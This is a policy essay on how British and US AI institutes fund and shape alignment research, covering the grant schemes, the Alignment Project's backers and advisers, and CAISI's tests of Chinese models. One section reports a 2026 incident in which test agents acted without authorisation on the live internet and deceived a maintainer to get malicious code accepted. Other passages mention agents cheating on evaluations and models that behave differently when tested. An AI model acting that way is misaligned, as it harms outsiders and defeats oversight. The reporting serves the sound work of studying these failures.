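The institute also funds outside researchers. It opened its Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme in October 2024, under its old name, and announced the winners in April 2025, seven weeks after the renaming. The institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes how it awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each from more than 300 applications. Two public research funders ran the review, and more than 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cyber-security company NCC Group, then assessed those on merit and potential impact, and the institute made the final choice.

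The winners suggest that the institute made little or no use of that last step to turn the scheme towards national security. They include a study of how workplaces can counter AI risks, led by Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London, an Oxford project on how AI should handle hard choices, and work on language models in clinics and on AI in judicial decisions. Other projects deal with the privacy of wearable devices and with AI agents that might learn to collude. A few have a direct security use, such as the Alan Turing Institute's study of AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents and an Imperial College project on keeping data confidential while a model processes it. However, outsiders can't tell how much security work the institute passed over without seeing the other 62 shortlisted proposals.

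The institute launched the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, after the renaming, with £5 million. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* presents it as a fund for areas critical to national security. The fund had four priority areas, and Hogarth indicated their range in his launch statement, which mentioned protecting AI systems against misuse, keeping human oversight of autonomous systems, ensuring that systems are aligned, and strengthening society against emerging threats. He called alignment and human oversight two of the key open questions in technical AI safety. The fund was therefore at least nominally open to alignment researchers from the start, even though it was justified by security.

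The grant rules gave the institute more influence over each project than the earlier scheme seems to have done. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply for £50,000 to £200,000. Applicants first sent in an expression of interest. Those who passed worked with a research sponsor from the institute, typically for about two weeks, to revise the full proposal before the final decision. This is similar to the concept-note stage that the Institute for Progress recommends for US agencies. The institute paid grants monthly in arrears against milestones.

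By late October 2026 the institute had not devoted a blog post to the Challenge Fund's winners or to a second round of either the Challenge Fund or the systemic scheme. Its grants page listed the systemic scheme as closed, with the 20 projects under way. Neither scheme shows signs of renewal, though this does not establish that both have ended. If every grant were the maximum size, the two together would fund only about 45 projects. The institute's larger effort to fund outside researchers was a separate scheme, the Alignment Project.

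### Alignment findings from cyber tests

In the summer of 2026, a routine cyber test accidentally produced one of the clearest alignment findings the institute has published. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent tries to solve a security challenge, and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems and an investigation followed. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in ten of the runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people to win approval for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

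This was an alignment failure in the sense used here, because no person wanted the attack. The operators had set a puzzle, and the agent turned to deceiving strangers to solve it. The institute wrote that this kind of goal-directed deception had until recently been "largely theoretical".

It is less certain how much the incident shows about the models. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most a model could do. It had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. Pinsent Masons, a law firm that covered the report, notes that some commentators had asked whether such incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools.

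The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since in some runs an agent behaved the same way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. The institute could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it thought the whole thing was a fictional test. The record of its actions could fit either belief, but a model that knowingly deceives real people has a worse problem than one that thinks it is playing a game.

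Of the 19 unauthorised actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, or about one in five. But one agent had left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used, so the nine cases were not independent. The institute traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by one agent.

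On 23 October the AI Security Institute followed up with an analysis, "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident", which examined why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack and drew wider lessons about model behaviour and oversight. Anthropic said it planned an alignment assessment of the same transcripts, and the institute said it intended to have METR, an independent evaluation group, review the incident.

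A week before the July episode was discovered, the institute had also reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September it published a closed simulation designed to measure the kind of behaviour it had first encountered by accident on the open internet. In the simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often than the company's earlier models.

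A programme built to measure what hostile people could do with AI therefore also produced evidence of how AI behaves without them. The security purpose plausibly helped. It gave the institute a reason to set long and very difficult tasks, and developers trusted it with models whose filters were off, which few foundation-funded researchers could expect. However, cyber tests mostly reveal the kinds of misbehaviour that cyber tasks provoke. They would miss a model that quietly does poor work on safety research, so the institute needed a separate evaluation for that, which it described in April 2026. Because it already had people working on alignment, the institute could also treat the incident as more than a security breach, whereas a purely cyber-security team might only have fixed the network settings.

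By the end of November the institute's directors were raising loss of control directly with the prime minister. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) briefed him on the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view, which they called highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham made human control of AI a central aim of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and the institute is to publish proposed international standards for the other governments to discuss.

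## The UK's Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025, less than six months after it was renamed, the AI Security Institute launched a fund for alignment research called the Alignment Project. The fund opened with more than £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, about three times the maximum combined payout of the institute's two earlier grant schemes.

A security body could take this on because ministers already saw losing control of AI as a threat to the country. In the UK government's press release for the launch, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Peter Kyle said alignment was "at the heart of the work the Institute has been leading since day one" and tied it to national security. He also expected the fund to help AI deliver growth and better public services. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, instead argued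 that alignment was under-resourced and that progress was too slow compared with the pace of AI development.

The government announced the first awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026), and by then it was justifying the fund mainly by the need for public trust. It argued that people would use AI more if they trusted it, and that wider use would raise productivity, speed up medical scans and create jobs. It did not mention national security. The fund's research goals stayed the same, so the reason ministers gave for the fund seems to have put few limits on the research.

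The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two goals, and applicants had to address at least one. The first is to prevent AI systems from taking actions "that pose risks to our collective security", even when they try to. The second is to design systems that do not attempt such actions. The institute called the first goal control and the second alignment in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

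Diplomats use "collective security" for states that promise to defend one another against an aggressor. In the fund's goals, the danger comes from the AI system itself and need not involve a hostile state or a criminal. The phrase therefore sounds like defence policy but excludes very little alignment research. When applicants asked whether they should aim at priority sectors such as defence and health, the AI Security Institute replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that they could, but that general methods were just as acceptable.

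### The money and who put it in

The fund had ten backers at its launch, including the institute itself, and six more by February 2026.

| Kind of backer | At the launch | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and research bodies | AI Security Institute; Canadian AI Safety Institute; Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR); UK Research and Innovation (UKRI); Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
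| Companies | Amazon Web Services; Anthropic | OpenAI; Microsoft |
| Philanthropies and private investors | Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Renaissance Philanthropy; Sympatico Ventures |

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the £12 million added after the launch and about a fifth of the total. Neither announcement of the fund's size included a figure for how much of the rest was public money. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits rather than cash.

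Private investors could also put venture capital into companies that applied, in return for equity. The institute told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the funder and the project, and that projects with venture capital might have to protect commercial or sensitive information. Any secrecy in the funded research may therefore come from investors as much as from the state. Grantees own what they develop, but they give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others, possibly including the AI companies in the coalition.

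OpenAI explained its reasons in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The company says laboratories like it are best placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. It wanted outsiders to work on conceptual and theoretical ideas that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working as models improved. In that case, it says, the field would especially need "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work".

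This argument is very close to the case for having funders who make different mistakes, and notably, a company made it about its own research. But OpenAI also decided where the boundary between outside research and its own should lie. If outsiders mostly do theory because the companies have the models, few people will be able to check the companies' practical alignment work, where independent judgment would be most useful.

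OpenAI says its money did not influence the selection process and only let the fund support more of the projects that had already been vetted. The dates fit this account, because the AI Security Institute had planned to make its funding decisions in November 2025, three months before OpenAI announced its grant. However, the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria, and its *How to apply* adds that funders other than the institute's own department could set their own grant terms. Outsiders can't tell how much the funders used these powers without knowing which funder paid for which project.

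A drawback of pooling the money is that a shared process run by one institute comes closer to a single judgment than sixteen organisations spending on their own, unless the backers use their right to score separately. But OpenAI would otherwise presumably have spent its £5.6 million on projects picked by its own staff, so giving the money to the institute replaced a company's judgment with a government body's.

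### How the institute chose 60 projects

Universities, non-profits, companies and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply, whatever the researchers' nationality, subject to checks on their finances and legal status. These rules are unusually open for a fund with a security justification. The institute also encouraged applicants it had rejected for the Challenge Fund, its security-themed scheme, to submit those projects to the Alignment Project.

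Applicants began with a short expression of interest. They had 500 words to describe a problem and their approach, another 500 for results and a timetable, and 200 for the budget. They also listed five earlier pieces of relevant work. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

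After checking who was eligible, the institute passed the applications to its research sponsors, members of its own staff who assessed them against five criteria:

- relevance to the fund's objectives
- feasibility within the time and budget
- innovation beyond small improvements to existing work
- "actionability", meaning tangible outputs and a route to using them
- the team's ability to deliver

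A proposal had to pass all five criteria to win funding. None of them requires a national-security use. The fourth could be hard for a mathematician to meet, because the guidance asks how the research fits the needs of industry or regulators, and a theorem about an idealised learner may not meet such needs for years. The institute said it had no preference between theory and experiment, so its staff may have applied the criterion leniently.

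This first review cut the field to 101, or roughly one in eight. It was also planned to be fast.

Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and the institute planned to notify applicants about a week later, although its staff could start reviewing early applications from 30 July. Reviewers working this quickly probably favour proposals whose value they recognise at once, which helps applicants who already use the reviewers' terms.

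Each shortlisted team then spent three or four weeks revising its proposal with a research sponsor. The sponsor could comment on the scope, methods, risks and budget, and the institute says the teams also sharpened their "theory of change", their account of how the research would make a difference. The institute kept sponsors off the final panel because it worried they would argue for the projects they had helped with. Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals, a moderation board considered them, and 60 projects in eight countries won grants.

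The institute's staff therefore rejected about 700 proposals, and the later reviewers and board only about 40. In the Systemic AI Safety Grants, more than 150 outside reviewers made the first cut instead. If a government is to add its own judgment about alignment research, it would do so through staff screening. But some of the institute's staff come from the AI companies themselves. In *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

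The call may also have influenced rejected applicants, as Mancuso and Broström found in Sweden. The effect is probably weaker here, since most of them had written only a few pages and received no individual feedback.

### The advisers and their other ties

Seven advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, and four of them have ties to AI laboratories, funders or AI safety organisations.

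Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) noted at the launch. OpenAI became a backer months later. Schmidt Sciences, a backer from the start, has given Kolter a grant and supported Bengio's safety research. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research. The institute recommended Redwood's list of research ideas to applicants, along with those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

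The other three hold university posts: Shafi Goldwasser at Berkeley, Andrea Lincoln at Boston University and Marcelo Mattar at New York University. Goldwasser and Lincoln, both computer scientists, praised the fund for seeking mathematical proofs that a system will behave as intended. Mattar studies psychology and neuroscience.

LawZero's award looks awkward, but there is no evidence that Bengio had any part in it. The advisers' stated role is to guide the fund, and the institute said it would consider conflicts of interest from the sponsors' first review onwards. More generally, the government keeps hearing from the same people. Bengio led the international report that Kyle cited in support of the renaming, he advises the fund, and his organisation receives money from it. If he is wrong about which risks matter most, he could mislead the government in all three roles, and officials could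 easily mistake his repeated view for agreement among different experts.

### What the grants pay for

The institute says the 60 projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. These six give some idea of the range:

| Project | Led from | Field | Research area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Machine learning | AI that is safe by design |
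| Mechanism and information design for alignment and control | Yale and MIT | Economics | Incentives and rules for AI systems |
| Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking | Stanford | Physics and machine learning | Predictable training |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Stanford | Engineering and mathematics | How training produces misaligned systems |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Stanford | Statistics and engineering | Learning what people want |
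| Test awareness | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Machine learning | Evaluation and models' internals |

Six projects are too few to show how the fund divided its money, and the institute picked the first three to illustrate its range. Still, none of the six depends on a human attacker, and all would fit comfortably in a charity's alignment programme.

LawZero is trying to build an AI system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. One part of the project tracks where web data comes from and how trustworthy it is, so that the model can separate facts from opinions and is less likely to copy bad habits from human writing. Another part splits the reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. The researchers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, since a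 system without goals has less reason to deceive anyone. Before adopting such a system, a developer would want to know whether it could compete with ordinary AI agents.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that people who follow their own interests still produce a good outcome, and on information design, the study of how to decide who learns what. With their colleagues, they are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time and the trade-offs this creates. They also study "memory design". A developer can make an AI system forget last week's conversation, which an employer cannot do to a worker, and this opens up ways of shaping the system's behaviour that economists have not had to consider with people.

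Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Many different settings of those numbers can perform well on the training data, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. This matters for alignment because some settings might make the model behave well for the wrong reasons. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed a method called Energy Conserving Descent, whose results follow a known probability distribution. The Stanford team will test it at a meaningful scale and see whether it can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions over simpler, misaligned ones. This assumes that someone can tell the two apart, or at least knows what mathematical property separates them.

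The fourth project is directly relevant to the institute's own tests. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping are studying whether models can detect that someone is testing them, and whether they behave differently when they do. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026), the grant pays five researchers to work on this full time for two years. They plan to release their measurement tools and data, and develop ways to reduce a model's awareness of tests. Better such tools might have helped the institute interpret its agent's behaviour in the July 2026 incident.

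The Tübingen announcement also shows how easily researchers can adopt a funder's language. It restates the two goals, including the phrase "collective security", and matches the project to six of the fund's priority areas. But it describes a standard alignment problem, and the researchers already led groups working on AI safety.

The remaining two projects are more theoretical. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's department of management science and engineering, describes Benjamin Van Roy's plan for a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk. John Duchi leads the other project, working with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari to study what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

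### Underrated areas and new people

In its LessWrong post, the institute said it had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". If so, the fund would be supporting work that the first group of funders misses, as a second group should.

The research agenda offers some support for the claim. The institute divided it into questions for separate disciplines, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "surprisingly theoretical / broad", citing information theory, game theory and cognitive science. One reader's surprise is slight evidence, but it comes from a community with close links to the philanthropic funders.

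The same agenda also reflects the institute's own interests. In the LessWrong post, the institute acknowledges that some areas have much more detail because its teams and collaborators had worked on them, and that many of the alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to check directly. In debate, one such method, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge decides between them. The institute said the extra detail did not signal importance, but applicants might reasonably have thought it did, since they knew the same teams would review their proposals.

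The grantees appear to include both newcomers to alignment and researchers already in the field. Bergemann and Morris look like the clearest newcomers, and the institute presents them as bringing economic tools to alignment from outside. The Tübingen researchers and LawZero, whose founder had philanthropic support, were already in the field. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Ganguli among the recipients of alignment grants in April 2022, under interpretability. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that advised on that round, had therefore already backed one of the people the institute chose to showcase, though for different research. Van Roy, Duchi and Johari are harder to place, because misalignment and human preferences are close to subjects that engineers and statisticians study anyway.

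The fund seems to have reached some people the philanthropists had missed, while paying several they already knew. The newcomers are also established academics. The institute welcomed applicants who were just starting to explore alignment, but told career changers without evidence of successful research that they were less likely to be approved.

Myers found that getting scientists to change topics is expensive, which may explain why the institute divided its questions by discipline. A grant of at most £1 million would probably not persuade an economist to become a machine learning engineer, but it might persuade one to apply mechanism design to a new kind of agent, because most of the skills carry over. The fund thus avoided much of the cost of getting scientists to change topics. The risk is that some of them continue their old research under a new title, which only their later publications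 could reveal.

### The fund's size next to others

The Alignment Project's £27 million covers 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. The total is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, about a third of that. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.

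That comparison slightly overstates the fund's size, because it sets one year of grants against projects that can last for two. Spread over two years, the money would be about one and a half times Open Philanthropy's annual figure. Philanthropists and companies provided some of the money, so the government did not add the whole sum to the field. Open Philanthropy's spending also varies. Its 2022 round for work with deep learning systems, which included Ganguli, came to $16.6 million according to Good Ventures and $15.7 million according to Open Philanthropy. Schmidt Sciences had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects through its own AI safety programme by the time it joined the coalition.

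In 2024, before the Alignment Project began, the UK's public research funding agency ARIA announced Safeguarded AI, a related £59 million programme without "security" in its name. It was more than twice the size that the Alignment Project eventually reached. Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at ARIA, said in the Alignment Project's launch release that the agency was particularly interested in working with the fund on "mathematically rigorous understanding and assurances for advanced AI systems", which would complement Safeguarded AI.

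The programme weakens the argument that alignment researchers need national-security framing to get public money, since in Britain they evidently did not. Security may still have helped the institute in particular, because its remit gave it a reason to run a fund and its access to the companies' models made it an attractive partner. ARIA is involved in both programmes, so they are not fully independent judgments. Both favour mathematical guarantees, and if that approach proves impractical for large AI models, the same mistake will have affected part of each programme.

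### The second round

When the institute announced the 60 awards in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. The government promised the same, and the institute's website still listed a summer opening in March. By August, the institute wrote that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to run further academic grant programmes. It gave no reason and did not name a successor programme.

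The simplest explanation is that the money had run out. By August the institute was reporting that the first round had awarded over £27 million, the whole sum announced in February. A second round would have needed new pledges, and the institute had promised that round before announcing any. The change also came soon after the institute moved to the Cabinet Office from the science department, which had funded it and run the application portal. Such a reorganisation could delay a grant scheme even if everyone involved still wanted it. Both explanations fit the dates, and both may be true.

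The funding gap matters most for the people the fund tried hardest to attract. The Alignment Project recommended that its projects last between six months and two years. After that, a researcher who already worked on alignment can take the next proposal to a foundation that knows the field, but an economist with one alignment grant can return to economics and has less reason to stay without a second round.

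## The US institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

In June 2025, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British government had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, but the new US name contains neither word. In the U.S. Department of Commerce statement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sounded suspicious of security as a justification, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Two sentences later, he promised that commercial AI would stay secure to "our national security standards". CAISI remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency.

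Lutnick's department gave CAISI six duties:

- write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"
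- assess what American and adversaries' AI systems can do, how widely people adopt foreign systems, and the state of international competition
- look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior"
- coordinate testing with other agencies, including the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and secure US dominance of international AI standards

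CAISI's list of duties does not include alignment or control. The duty on backdoors comes closest, since many alignment researchers also look for covert behaviour in models, but it covers only adversaries' systems. If an American model developed a hidden goal by accident during training, CAISI's staff would have to study it under a more general duty. They could probably do so, because the department's introduction to the list mentions threats within systems developed "in the U.S. and abroad".

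The word "demonstrable" matters more because, read literally, it excludes any risk that nobody has yet shown to be real, which in mid-2025 included much of the concern about losing control of AI. It excluded less a year later, after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had gone rogue and carried out a cyber-attack on Hugging Face, an open-source AI company. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman and CAISI's main champion in the House, told a hearing that this "loss of control" underscored the urgency of CAISI's mission, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The remit can therefore grow as evidence comes in, but it gives staff little reason to study failures before they happen, and preventing such failures is a large part of alignment research.

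### What the institute did under its old name

The institute's security framing predated its new name. On 20 November 2024, under President Biden, it set up and chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The founding members came from four departments: Defense, including the National Security Agency; Energy, including ten national laboratories; Homeland Security, including its cyber-security agency; and Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health. They were to test advanced models together in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber-security and conventional military capabilities. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* justified this partly by the need to stop adversaries from misusing American innovation. The 2025 duty to coordinate with other agencies therefore mostly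 describes what the institute was already doing.

By May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST did not name the newer ones. The taskforce's growth is hard to measure because the founding list mixes whole departments with offices inside them.

Other parts of the early programme changed more. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that in March 2024 the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described a vision centred on reducing the risks of AI models, with a focus on watermarking, which marks AI-made content so that people can tell it from the real thing. She also wanted to work with allied countries so that companies could compete on equal terms. NIST lists other early activities, including guidelines on misuse, a joint pre-release test of a model with the British institute, and the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes.

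| In 2024 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reducing the risks of AI models in general | Tests focus on demonstrable risks to national security |
| Watermarking | Not among the six duties |
| Guidelines on misuse | Guidelines on the security of AI systems |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Continued, with five companies by July 2026 |
| TRAINS | Continued, with more agencies |
| Joint tests with the British institute | Continued in 2025 |
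| A level playing field agreed with allies | Opposing foreign regulation and seeking US dominance of standards |

Most of the practical work survived, which is why FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded in June 2025 that the body's primary role "appears to be more or less the same". The largest change was in its purpose abroad, since the institute was set up partly to find common rules with allies and now has a duty to argue against some of those allies' rules.

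### Steering without grants

None of the six duties involves funding outside researchers, and CAISI could hardly afford to on its budget of about $10 million a year. Myers estimated that it costs roughly $4 million to change one biomedical scientist's research by 30 percent. At that rate, CAISI's entire budget would shift the work of two or three scientists by that much. CAISI instead influences research through what it measures and whom it brings together.

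CAISI's measurements can change what companies work on. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that both companies made concrete security improvements because of research and tests CAISI carried out with AISI. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, by July 2026 CAISI was also examining unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Companies that expect government testers to try to hijack their AI agents have a good reason to employ people who can prevent it, but testing gives them no such reason to study hidden goals if testers never look for them.

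An agency with a narrow testing remit can still run into alignment problems. CAISI's research blog has a post on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a problem AISI also encountered in its cyber tests. Any agency that relies on test scores needs to know when a model has cheated to get them.

CAISI could convene people partly because NIST had formed a research consortium with companies, universities and other organisations. In March 2025, three months before the renaming, NIST reportedly changed the agreement that members sign, dropping the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and adding a request to reduce "ideological bias". These reports remain unconfirmed, so they are weaker evidence than the June statement. If they are accurate, NIST signalled to a large group of researchers which topics it no longer favoured, without cancelling any grants. Mancuso and Broström's Swedish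 results suggest that such a signal could matter even to people who receive no funding.

The consortium's later description points in the same direction. In 2026, NIST said the consortium would focus on "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups on different aspects of measuring and evaluating AI. Measurement can still serve safety research, and the description doesn't rule that out.

### The evaluations of Chinese models

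CAISI's best-known publications report its tests of models from China. Most of these models are open-weight, meaning the developers publish their internal numbers and anyone can download and run them.

The series of evaluations began in September 2025 with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned about censorship in their answers. In November, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, replaced it as the most capable Chinese model but trailed the leading American models by about eight months (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according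 to CAISI evaluation*).

CAISI gives a fuller account of its methods in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. The testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers. They measured its general abilities, its skill at cyber-attacks, its resistance to hijacking and the strength of its safeguards. These are some of the capability scores, in percent, next to those of two American models:

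| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in a browser engine into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult security puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
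| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

GLM-5.2 is far behind in cyber-attacks and on PortBench. It is about level in science and mathematics, where every model scores so highly that the tests barely separate them.

To combine such results, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model solves half the tasks of a given difficulty, the stronger one should solve about 91 percent. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber skills, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

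CAISI adds most to what developers publish through its own benchmarks. Z.ai placed the coding ability of its model, GLM-5.2, between those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private so that no developer can train on it. Similarly, DeepSeek V4 looked roughly equal to the leading American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, but it fell behind on several of CAISI's.

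Because CAISI is charged with securing American dominance, it could have an interest in finding Chinese models inferior. NIST partly addressed this concern by committing CAISI to its overall set of benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4. CAISI also published favourable results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, judging it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release and finding that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. I think these are serious measurements, though CAISI's mandate can still influence what it chooses to measure.

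The findings on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests in the test, but it refused none of ten longer tasks that required it to build an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Even reliable refusals would give limited protection, because people who download an open-weight model can remove its tendency to refuse.

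The assessment has no test for backdoors, even though CAISI's duties mention them by name, and none for whether the model deceives its users or resists control. Backdoors are very hard to find when only the attacker knows the trigger, so the omission may reflect the state of the science more than CAISI's priorities. The published tests of GLM-5.2 cover what the model can do and how easily people can misuse it, rather than misalignment.

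### Money, leaders and legal basis

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two, so the renaming did not change its budget. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the July hearing that CAISI could use more resources because the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted it to attract talented people for "tours of duty". These would bring in up-to-date knowledge but also, as in Britain, people who learned the subject at AI companies.

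CAISI has no statutory basis, so a commerce secretary can change its name and duties with a press release. Obernolte's bill, which the House science committee approved unanimously on 25 June 2026, would establish it in law, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, and that he also tried to lift a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. The bill would also rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which is closer to the name of its British counterpart.

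CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its budget. In April 2026, days after Collin Burns became director, officials asked him to resign. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says the White House had realised that Burns used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, left in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head.

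The removal of Burns is relevant to whether government can offer independent judgment. Keeping former company employees out of the top job might reduce industry's influence. But Burns is at least as likely to have lost the job because he had worked for Anthropic in particular as because he came from industry. The administration was clashing with Anthropic over the use of its models, and in June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting the company.

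### After the White House measures of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Researchers normally use the new term for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, but TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the order, for now, applies it to the same technologies as before. In the institute's second renaming, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its written mandate did not change. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and a few references to NIST's laboratories simplified.

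The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading technology executives signed the same day, could matter more. Under the voluntary accord, companies agreed to monitor their most advanced models' capabilities "and alignment" during training and use, commission independent outside assessments, and set up board committees to receive the results (Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026)). The accord also lists cyber, biological and chemical threats. It therefore covers alignment, which is missing from CAISSI's duties, but makes the companies responsible for it.

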